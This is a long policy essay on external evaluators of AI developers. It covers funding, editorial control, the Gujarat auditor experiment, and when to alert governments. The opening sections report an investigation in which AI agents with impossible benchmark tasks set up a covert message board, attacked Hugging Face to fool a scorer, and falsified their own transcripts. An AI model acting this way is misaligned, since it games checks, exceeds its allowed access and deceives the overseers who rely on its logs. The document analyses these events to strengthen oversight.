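OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents turned part of the store into a message board.

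About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and roughly 700 of them later joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw, and they were trying to fool that check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

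Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

These findings rule out a single faulty agent as the cause. They also help explain why the agents attacked, which nobody could have worked out from the damage at Hugging Face. The investigators are more cautious about the agents' motives than about how many agents there were, because AI models classified the agents' reasoning and there wasn't time to check much of it by hand.

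The investigation also shows how much an outside observer's findings depend on who chooses the records. The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 80 selected transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

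METR had already proposed a broader set of records on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones, saying the full set would take substantially longer to assemble. After the coverage estimate, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search that the investigators could understand. They repeated their check on 100 random messages, found exactly where an agent had written 93 of them, and believed that another six also came from agents in the new set.

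They concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That may be slightly too strong, because a true share of 95% would still have given about a 4% chance of matching 99 or more messages out of 100. But the check is a good model for other investigations because it used one set of records to test another and didn't rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were complete.

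The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record of an action didn't match what had happened. They found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. If the work had ended after two days, they would have missed the finding that matters most to anyone who monitors agents by reading their logs.

All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They couldn't rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They thought this unlikely because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a second log that the agents couldn't reach.

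The AI agents that did much of the investigators' analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one, and Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

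The investigators couldn't run the research model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident. They could read what it had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same again, or something worse. They also couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for it, although they say staff were forthcoming and they spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

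The agreed scope covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI, though OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether its planned remedies would work. OpenAI published its own report the same day, and the investigators hadn't seen it in advance or checked its claims.

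According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require investigators to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, staff interviews and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. A deeper investigation would involve retraining models with parts of the data removed to see what had caused the behaviour. In August, the investigators had the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts.

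Without the training records, the outside observers couldn't determine whether the attack was an isolated failure or part of a pattern. Their report therefore neither supports nor contradicts California's later allegation of more than 80 incidents in OpenAI's tests.

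## Whether money and editorial control bend the findings

METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026), although OpenAI supplied free computing credits. Reuters reports that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry that they might deter developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting.

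A monitor can depend on a company for more than money, because the company may also choose who does the monitoring, decide whether to give them access again, and approve what they publish. A rule against one kind of dependence may not prevent the others. For example, METR takes no money from developers, but it needs their permission to see almost anything that isn't public.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

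The best evidence on whether dependence changes findings comes from factories in India. In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

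Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to use the new system for two years. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so the system is the most likely cause of any large difference between them later. If plants had volunteered, the cleanest ones might have come forward, making the new system look better than it was.

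Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. In the first year, a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. This was enough to do the work properly and make a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not which readings it would cover. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

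The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, the share of audits with such a false reading was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%.

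The researchers also measured pollution in both groups about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system, a modest difference relative to how widely plants vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully where the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. So the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors. This is the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that hiring people of good character isn't enough.

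The experiment can't show which part of the new system produced the effect, since the researchers introduced the parts as a package. They think the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors, because an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business. The researchers also have some weaker evidence, not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped in its own right.

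### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors, but the findings still seem to be a reason to worry about the auditors whom developers would choose and pay under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. Auditors in Gujarat told regulators what their clients wanted them to hear, even though they risked losing their certificates. Accreditation may therefore not be enough to keep developers' auditors honest.

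Back-checks are harder to apply to AI evaluations. A pollution reading has a right answer, which a second team can find with the same equipment a few days later. METR's conclusion that companies' agents "plausibly" had the means to start a small rogue deployment was a judgement, and another honest evaluator might have disagreed. Back-checks would suit narrower work. For example, a second group could run the same test on the same checkpoint or reread a random fifth of the transcripts.

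The Gujarat experiment also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas AI has a few frontier developers and not many more groups able to assess them. The plants reduced their pollution because a regulator was ready to punish them. Without such a regulator for AI, evaluators could become more truthful without any developer changing its behaviour.

AI evaluators also face different temptations. A Gujarat auditor could make money by skipping the measurements and inventing the numbers. Nobody has shown that any AI evaluator does this, and groups such as METR would lose most of their influence if anyone caught them doing it. An evaluator is more likely to leave out an awkward finding or word it gently. People in Gujarat had long suspected that audits were unreliable, but only independent measurements showed how bad the problem was. AI evaluations have no comparable check, so the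 size of any bias is unknown.

### A business partner as evaluator

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, but it said in the same announcement that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) centres on this contradiction.

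Direct payment may be a smaller problem than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to persuade companies to use Claude more widely, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Accenture therefore earns money by helping its clients use the product that Faculty, its subsidiary, is supposed to assess. If Faculty reported a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could lose business with customers who have nothing to do with the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues' proposal to make firms keep auditing separate from consulting is meant to prevent this conflict.

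On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The number of signatories later passed 200. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they want evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant commercial business with developers, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture's existing partnership is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

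A month later, Anthropic published its own test, which says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass, since a consultancy its size could presumably survive losing Anthropic as a client. The letter sets a stricter standard on this point, and I think it's right to, since a company can want to keep a client it doesn't need.

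The choice of Accenture has some merit. It has relevant experience through Faculty, which worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute before Accenture bought it, according to Pulse 2.0's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Specialist Faculty*. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one developer, but it would still depend just as much on the industry.

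| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Anthropic | METR's donors |
| Who chooses the monitor | The plant | Chance | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Other business with the company | Possible repeat work | None through the scheme | A joint business group | None known |
| Company's control over the text | None formally, but it could shop for a lenient auditor | None | Greater than over METR's | No veto; narrow redactions |

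Ownership could create a similar conflict at OpenAI. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Who pays METR

METR avoids these conflicts by relying on donations. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for its work inside Anthropic. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, more than five times the $13.6 million it received in contributions in all of 2024. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore not threaten its finances as it would those of a firm that relies on fees.

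Donors can also have a stake in an evaluator's findings. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule, as AFP describes it, covers companies and executives but doesn't mention investors. A donor with Anthropic shares would gain if METR found the company safe, or found OpenAI less safe. A donor who fears a catastrophe might prefer alarming findings. None of this shows that donors have influenced METR's work. Readers could judge the risk better if evaluators had to disclose such ties, as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors.

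Most small groups can't raise $71 million. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in their favour. He was arguing for government oversight of evaluators, which his organisation promotes, but the Gujarat results support his concern.

### What METR left out

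METR needs access from AI companies regardless of how it is funded. It has been unusually open about this, listing among the weaknesses of its spring pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. METR says this affected both the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, METR would have reported on the other four, and readers wouldn't have known about the fifth. There is no sign that this happened.

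The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.

METR sometimes held back unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful writer would cut such claims anyway, but METR connects these cuts to its need for good relationships, and a reader can't tell whether it cut weak praise just as readily.

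METR stands by the report's conclusions despite all this, and there is good evidence that it will criticise a company it depends on. In May 2026, METR said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR (2026) had also published both its original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences, so anyone could see how its criticism had changed.

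METR is well known, so its experience may not be typical of other evaluators. Anthropic would have attracted bad publicity if it had dropped METR after a critical review, but few people would notice if a developer stopped inviting a smaller group. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

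### The bargaining over publication

Amodei wrote in a September essay that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which came out ten days after the essay, was still written under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

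Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it would have no veto over METR.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

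These replies don't rebut much of the story. Anthropic didn't deny that the description fitted some of its discussions, and a company can have a lot of control over a report without approving the full text. Reuters' sources may have had their own reasons to talk, since publicity during a negotiation would probably help the evaluators. But Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but in a safety report the confidential information may be the evidence for the findings.

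Anthropic's rule for new evaluators is hard to defend. A newcomer has less reputation to protect than an established evaluator and more to gain from another invitation, so readers have more reason to want its report not to depend on the company's approval. A newcomer is also more likely to make mistakes, but that is a good reason to let the company comment on a draft. Brundage and colleagues would likewise give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions.

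### What developers have to protect

The companies' worries about secrecy are reasonable. Both could soon go public at very high valuations, and they fear that embedded evaluators could take their methods to a rival. A detailed account of how an agent got past a monitoring system could also help someone do it again.

Evaluators can lose secrets without meaning to. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and has held confidential information from four competing developers, so it is an obvious target for anyone who wants to spy on all four.

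Some of the precautions under discussion would weaken the monitoring. Having company employees observe the embedded teams might discourage other employees from speaking freely. Barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time would reduce leaks between rivals, but it would also leave the evaluator with fewer alternatives if the relationship with that developer broke down.

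Evaluators also have private material, including their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect this material particularly badly, and explores cryptography and specialised hardware that could let evaluators and developers work together without revealing everything to each other.

A company can act on any of these reasons without controlling an evaluator's opinions. For example, it can protect a design by removing its description and still let the evaluator say that the design makes the model harder to monitor.

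### Separate remedies for separate kinds of dependence

Anthropic supports pooled funding in principle, and the industry can afford it. If Anthropic paid its promised $1 billion into a common fund, the fund would get an average of $200 million a year, nearly 15 times METR's total contributions in 2024. Companies would have to commit the money for several years, because a developer that could cut its contribution after a bad report could still pressure the evaluators. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. That is a fair reason to start before a fund exists, but it weakens the longer the arrangement lasts.

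Pooled funding wouldn't have prevented the omissions in METR's pilot, because METR wasn't taking the companies' money. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would be more useful. A public agency or independent board could draw a group at random from a list of qualified ones, and the developer would have to admit that group and let it return. Even with only three groups on the list, a developer couldn't count on getting the most lenient one. Developers would object that they can't trust a group they don't know with their secrets, so the agency or board would have to check each group's security first. It would also need legal powers to enforce its assignments, because a company could otherwise ignore the ones it doesn't like.

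Back-checks would help keep the assigned evaluators careful. In Gujarat, the colleges that did them could never be hired to audit the plants in the study, so they had nothing to gain by pleasing the owners or discrediting a competitor. A government institute such as AISI might do back-checks in AI, but it would also need a right of access, as Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests shows.

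If redaction categories are set in advance, a developer must state its reasons for secrecy before it knows what the evaluator will find, so it cannot invent one later to suppress something embarrassing. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider vital intellectual property can overlap with the evidence of risk, and a category as broad as "commercially sensitive" would let a developer withhold much of that evidence. The categories need to be narrow, and someone other than the developer should settle disputes about what they cover.

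The least burdensome remedy is to let evaluators say when something is missing from a report, which doesn't require the company to reveal any secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR has this right at Anthropic. The remedy works best if the evaluator reports every removal, because readers can then assume that a report without such notes is complete. They couldn't assume this in the spring pilot, because METR mentioned only the removals it thought highly relevant. OpenAI's promise that evaluators can disclose "major" redactions has the same weakness.

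METR could treat exits the same way by naming every participant before its next industry-wide assessment begins. Some companies might then refuse to join, since the option of leaving silently may be part of why four agreed to the pilot. But a refusal at the start would at least be public, and a company that left halfway through would have to explain why.

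## When and how a concern should go to a government

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer and controls what it publishes still has to decide what to do with a worrying finding. If it goes to a government too early, it may be wrong and harm a company, and officials may take its next warning less seriously, but if it waits until it is certain, the danger it found may cause harm before it reports. How much proof it needs and how long it can wait depend on the kind of concern.

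### Breaches, broken promises, dangers and emergencies

A monitor reporting a breach of the law needs documents that show what the company did or failed to do. The monitor also has to name the legal duty, but doesn't have to show that anyone was in danger. The Midas Project made this kind of complaint about OpenAI's missing risk levels, relying on California's SB 53. A monitor can usually take a few weeks to get such a complaint right, unless the company might delete the records.

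Showing that a company broke a voluntary promise takes similar evidence, but a government may have no power to act on it. OpenAI promised SecureBio five business days with Astra and gave it four, and it is hard to see what an agency could have done about that. The monitor should ask the company for an explanation and then publish its findings, but it should first check whether the promise has legal force. OpenAI's promise to add an independent director, for example, was part of an agreement with California's attorney general.

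A monitor can find a danger even when the developer has done nothing wrong. When Britain's AISI bypassed the safeguards on GPT-5.5 in six hours, it didn't show that OpenAI had broken a law or a promise. AISI is part of the government, but a private evaluator could have made the same discovery. The monitor needs a result that someone else can repeat, and should say how confident it is in that result. It should tell the developer within days, because only the developer can fix the model. It should tell a government if the developer doesn't fix the fault, or if rival models probably share it.

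A threat is imminent if the harm has started or could start within days, for example because AI agents have broken into another company's servers. The monitor then has only hours to respond, so it should act on partial evidence. The company under attack needs the warning at least as urgently as any government does.

A concern can change from one kind to another. Employees reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, when the concern was still a dangerous finding. It became an emergency in July, and by November California was suing.

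### How sure is sure enough?

A simple rule from decision theory is to warn when the expected value of a warning is higher than that of silence. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the benefit of a true warning and C the harm from a false one, and let silence have a value of zero. The expected value of a warning is then pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C).

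If a true warning would do as much good as a false one would do harm, the monitor should warn when it thinks the danger is more likely real than not. If a true warning would do nine times as much good, the monitor should warn when it thinks the probability of danger is above 10%. The harm from a false warning includes the company's losses, the officials' wasted time and the damage to the monitor's reputation and access. A true warning does less good as the danger gets closer, because there is less time to prevent it, and does little good if the recipient can't do anything.

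The same evidence can justify a private question to the developer but not a public accusation. The question does very little harm if the concern turns out to be groundless, whereas the accusation could drive away customers. A monitor might reasonably ask the question if it thinks the concern is 5% likely to be correct, but make the accusation only at 80%.

The rule gives strange results for catastrophes. If B is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. If 2% of developers are hiding a serious danger at any time, then under the rule the monitor should always warn about all of them, without looking at any evidence. An agency couldn't use such warnings to decide whom to inspect. The 2% rate is a reasonable argument for a law that covers every developer, such as one requiring audits, but a monitor that names one company needs evidence about that company.

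### Thirteen alarms, three dangers

Even a fairly accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose a monitor checks ten developers every quarter for five years, and four of those 200 checks (2%) involve a real danger. Suppose also that it catches 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other checks. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The monitor will catch about three of the four dangers and raise about ten false alarms, so an official who receives one of its 13 alarms has about a one in four chance of being warned of a real danger.

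At those odds, an alarm is worth sending only if a true one does about three times as much good as a false one does harm. The monitor could improve the odds by requiring stronger evidence before sending an alarm, or by having someone else check each one.

| | Alarms | True | False | Dangers missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 13.0 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 25% |
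| One stricter check (catches 40%, errs on 1%) | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 45% |
| Two independent checks, each as accurate as the first | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 84% |

Adding a second check works much better than making the first one stricter, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer reads the same misleading records and repeats half of the first reviewer's false alarms, only about a third of the confirmed warnings will be true. So the second reviewer should use a different source where possible, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they compared the agents' message board with the agents' transcripts.

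The second check also rejects some real dangers. Of the ten or so alarms that fail it, about 6% are real, which is three times the rate for an average quarter. A monitor can therefore grade its warnings. It could put all 13 alarms to the developers as questions, brief an agency on those with some further support, and publicly accuse a company only when an alarm passes the second check. If it tells the agency that a warning has a one in four chance of being right, it hasn't misled anyone when three out of four such warnings prove wrong. It should also record how its graded warnings turn out, so that officials can judge whether about a quarter of the warnings it rates at one in four are right.

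A monitor can also lose credibility by staying silent. In the example, the stricter monitor misses more than half of the real dangers. If one of those dangers hurts people and the public learns that the monitor had seen signs of it, people will reasonably wonder what else the monitor has kept quiet about. This risk is greatest for embedded evaluators, since a company can present their silence as approval.

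### Telling the developer first

Software security researchers have long dealt with this problem. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker in private and sets a date for publication, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has typically given makers 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Private notice gives the maker a chance to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, and the deadline discourages the maker from doing nothing.

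A monitor of AI developers could follow a similar sequence. It would confirm the finding, tell the developer and set a deadline, then brief an agency in confidence, and finally publish the finding. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that agents in a test environment can reach the internet, although the developer wrote in its risk report that they can't. The evaluator asks a colleague to reproduce the connection and saves the network record where the agents can't alter it. The same day, the evaluator asks the developer to stop those tests within 48 hours and to explain within two weeks whether agents used the connection in earlier tests.

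If the developer does both, the evaluator can describe the episode in its next report. If the tests continue, the evaluator briefs a government agency, sharing its evidence, how confident it is and the developer's reply. If the agency doesn't act either, the evaluator tells the public that the test environment is not sealed, without explaining how to get out of it.

The deadlines should be much shorter than 90 days. The three OpenAI releases that the Midas Project examined all came out between June and September, so a developer could replace a model before a three-month deadline expired. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on AI audits, gives a sense of what is practical. It would give a very large developer seven days to say what it will do after an auditor withdraws a favourable finding.

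The private stages of raising a concern matter more for AI than for ordinary software. Outsiders can't check a claim about a developer's internal tests the way anyone with a copy of a program can check a published flaw. If the developer denies the claim, the public has to choose whom to believe. An agency that can demand the records could settle the dispute, which is a good reason to brief one before going public.

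A monitor may also have good reason to skip a stage. It shouldn't warn the developer first if the developer might destroy evidence or try to identify an employee who spoke up, or if managers have already ignored the same warning. It can skip the confidential briefing if no agency has power over the problem. In an emergency, it should contact the developer, the likely victims and the authorities at once and confirm the details afterwards. If the details would help somebody carry out an attack, it should delay publishing longer than any other stage.

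### Europe's alerts and complaints

Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request safeguards. The panel can also use an alert to argue that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, which carries stricter duties.

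*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel, currently 31 of 60 experts, has to approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer.

The vote is a second check that should keep out weak alarms. It could also be slow, although the regulation lets the panel adopt a procedure that counts silence as agreement. Getting evidence is harder, because the panel's designated member needs the support of a third of the experts to ask for a developer's records and must show that the panel can't do its task without those records. The AI Office can still refuse the request. It has to explain a refusal, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closed an alert. The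 experts have promised confidentiality, so they may not be able to tell the public about an alert the office ignored.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from a panel of scientific advisers for a year, until it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so for the first ten months there was nobody to send an alert.

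The panel has since had some influence less formally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. It mentions no qualified alert. Contributing questions was probably quicker than issuing an alert, but the panel can do so only when the office wants its help.

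The European Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk of METR among the experts on the panel. He has read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack that most of the others presumably haven't seen. Whether he could use them to support an alert would depend on what METR agreed with OpenAI.

People outside the panel have fewer options. They could give evidence at a hearing, which the panel's chair may request if three members want one. But the Commission publishes the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing is no use for a confidential warning.

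They could also try the AI Act's two complaint procedures, neither of which is anonymous. Anyone can complain under Article 85 about an AI system within the AI Office's remit, but not about a developer's duties for general-purpose models, as Help Net Security explains. Those duties include assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 89 covers these duties, but it is open only to "downstream providers", meaning companies that build their own products on somebody else's model.

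A European charity that found a flaw in OpenAI's risk assessment would have no formal right to complain to the AI Office. It could write to the office anyway, or ask a downstream provider, which does have that right, to complain. Few may agree, because they would have to sign a complaint against a supplier they depend on. An employee with inside knowledge would be better off, because the office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports.

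### Whom to tell in the United States

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but it has to review only the developers' reports. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal channel that also accepts both but requires review only of developers' reports. Both channels are for incidents, so an evaluator who found a weakness that hadn't yet caused one would have nothing to report through them.

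Evidence that a developer has broken the law naturally goes to an attorney general. According to California's lawsuit, the state's investigators obtained an admission from OpenAI of more than 80 incidents. No charity could have forced the company to make that admission. But an attorney general can only enforce existing laws, and many dangerous practices are legal.

Legislators can act even when a company hasn't broken a rule. They can question it about anything, hold a hearing and close gaps in the law. But they can't order it to stop a test, and a member of the minority party can't compel it to answer. A monitor also has to consider whether a legislator will keep technical details confidential and whether they will use the warning in an election campaign.

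The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers, may be the best place to take a finding that needs technical judgement. It could repeat the test and press the developer in private, but it couldn't order a fix. No American agency currently has clear power to act when an evaluator brings strong evidence of something dangerous but legal.

### Contracts that block a warning

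An evaluator's contract may forbid it to share the developer's confidential information with anyone else, including government agencies unless the contract exempts them. Evaluators have argued with Anthropic and OpenAI mostly about what evaluators may publish, but an evaluator could win the right to publish its conclusions and still be unable to show an official the evidence.

The law only partly protects evaluators who report concerns to officials. American trade secrets law has an exception for such reports, but it may not cover an evaluator whose finding involves no breach of the law, and SB 53 protects only a developer's own staff. A small evaluator might be unwilling to risk a ruinous lawsuit, even though a developer would look terrible if it sued over a true warning. The developer could also end the evaluator's access without suing.

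A contract can also prevent a timely warning. If the developer has 30 days to review anything the evaluator wants to disclose, the evaluator can't warn anyone about an attack that is happening today. If the evaluator has to give notice first, the developer will know about every confidential briefing in advance.

The simplest remedy is a contract clause that lets the evaluator brief named agencies without the developer's permission and, in an emergency, without notice. Developers could reasonably insist on secure handling but would have little other reason to object, since the agencies would have to keep the information confidential and rivals would never see it. Without such a clause, the evaluator could suggest that an agency request certain records itself, though even that may breach a strict contract.

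The FRONTIER Act would partly solve the problem by requiring evaluators to report, but only if they are licensed organisations that assess very large developers. An auditor working for a smaller developer would have no duty to report an emergency, and the bill would let that developer impose confidentiality requirements. Officials would receive a redacted audit report, but the developer would have up to 30 days to send it.

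### Seventy-two hours to tell the Commerce Department

Anthropic has proposed a similar duty. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that the company had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill under which outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the report and adds Anthropic's reply that the draft reflects a policy framework the company had published earlier in the year.

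In the same article, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and says it is more than other leading developers have done. But he considers it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, which also has a 72-hour rule.

| | Anthropic's draft, as reported | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers whose evaluators must report | In Anthropic's framework, those with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
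| Evaluators | Registered with the Commerce Department | Licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Possible causes | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model that evades control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised acts such as theft or extortion |
| When the 72 hours start | When the evaluator completes its assessment | When the evaluator determines that there is an imminent risk |
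| Who can stop the model | A federal judge, at the department's request | The commerce secretary |
| Status in late November 2026 | Private draft | Bill before the House |

The starting point of the 72 hours could matter a great deal. If an evaluator found an imminent danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment, the FRONTIER Act would require a report that week. Under Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, the evaluator might not have to report for another two months. Responsible evaluators would surely report at once anyway, but a legal duty is meant to cover those who wouldn't.

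The bills differ most clearly over who can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if there wasn't time. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final one. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that this would apply even if officials had found an imminent risk.

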